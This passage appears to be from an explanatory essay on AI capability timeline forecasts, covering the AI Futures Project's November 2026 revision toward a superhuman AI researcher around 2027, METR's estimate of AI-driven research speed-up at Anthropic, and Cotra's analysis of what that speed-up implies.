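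These misses mostly came from treating one disappointing model, or one method with shrinking returns, as a limit on the whole field. They provide little evidence for or against the separate argument that chips, power and money will run short, which mostly concerns 2028 to 2030. One sceptical forecast, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, has a firm date in its title.

### The revision of November 2026

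In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year, while their medians were somewhat later. These are consistent because a forecast can peak in one year and still put most of its probability on later years.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, gained some credibility from a 2021 post forecasting the years to 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says the post reads like a garbled but basically reasonable history, though that assessment comes from a co-author of *AI 2027* and is not independent.

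The group's dates have moved in both directions. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 for an AI that a company would keep even if it meant laying off all its human software engineers. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved that date to mid-2028. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead hardly changed their dates in August's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

On November 10, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, forecast a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This roughly means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had previously given only a 50% chance of it before 2029. The update also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. Other forecasters also moved their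 dates earlier that month. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the group Sentinel changed its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

The largest reason for the revision was METR's assessment of Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues calculate from METR's figures that AI alone has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Under their most aggressive model in August, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%.

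Cotra explains why a factor of 1.7 would require a much larger speed-up in the researchers' own work. Growth in computing accounts for part of the progress and hasn't sped up, so for overall progress to double, better methods have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding those methods takes researchers and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the researchers' effective speed has to rise by the square of that, or four to nine times. Discoveries also get harder as the easy ones run out, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times today. Anthropic's staff report about twelve times, which is close, but the programmers in METR's trial were badly wrong about their own speed, and Cotra's estimate depends on the assumed balance between researchers and computing.

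Lifland and colleagues then projected the recent trends forward in several ways:

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |
| Straight line through the models' research judgment | July or September 2027 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does | Late 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |

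The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods use information from the same company, and some rely on reports from its staff. If METR's figure is too high, as METR acknowledges it may be, the early dates would all move later.

Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but think it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. They had not worked out why their August model was so wrong. The forecast also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, though they argue for such a slowdown in the same post. If companies or governments follow that advice, there could be no superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027, and the forecast would remain untested.
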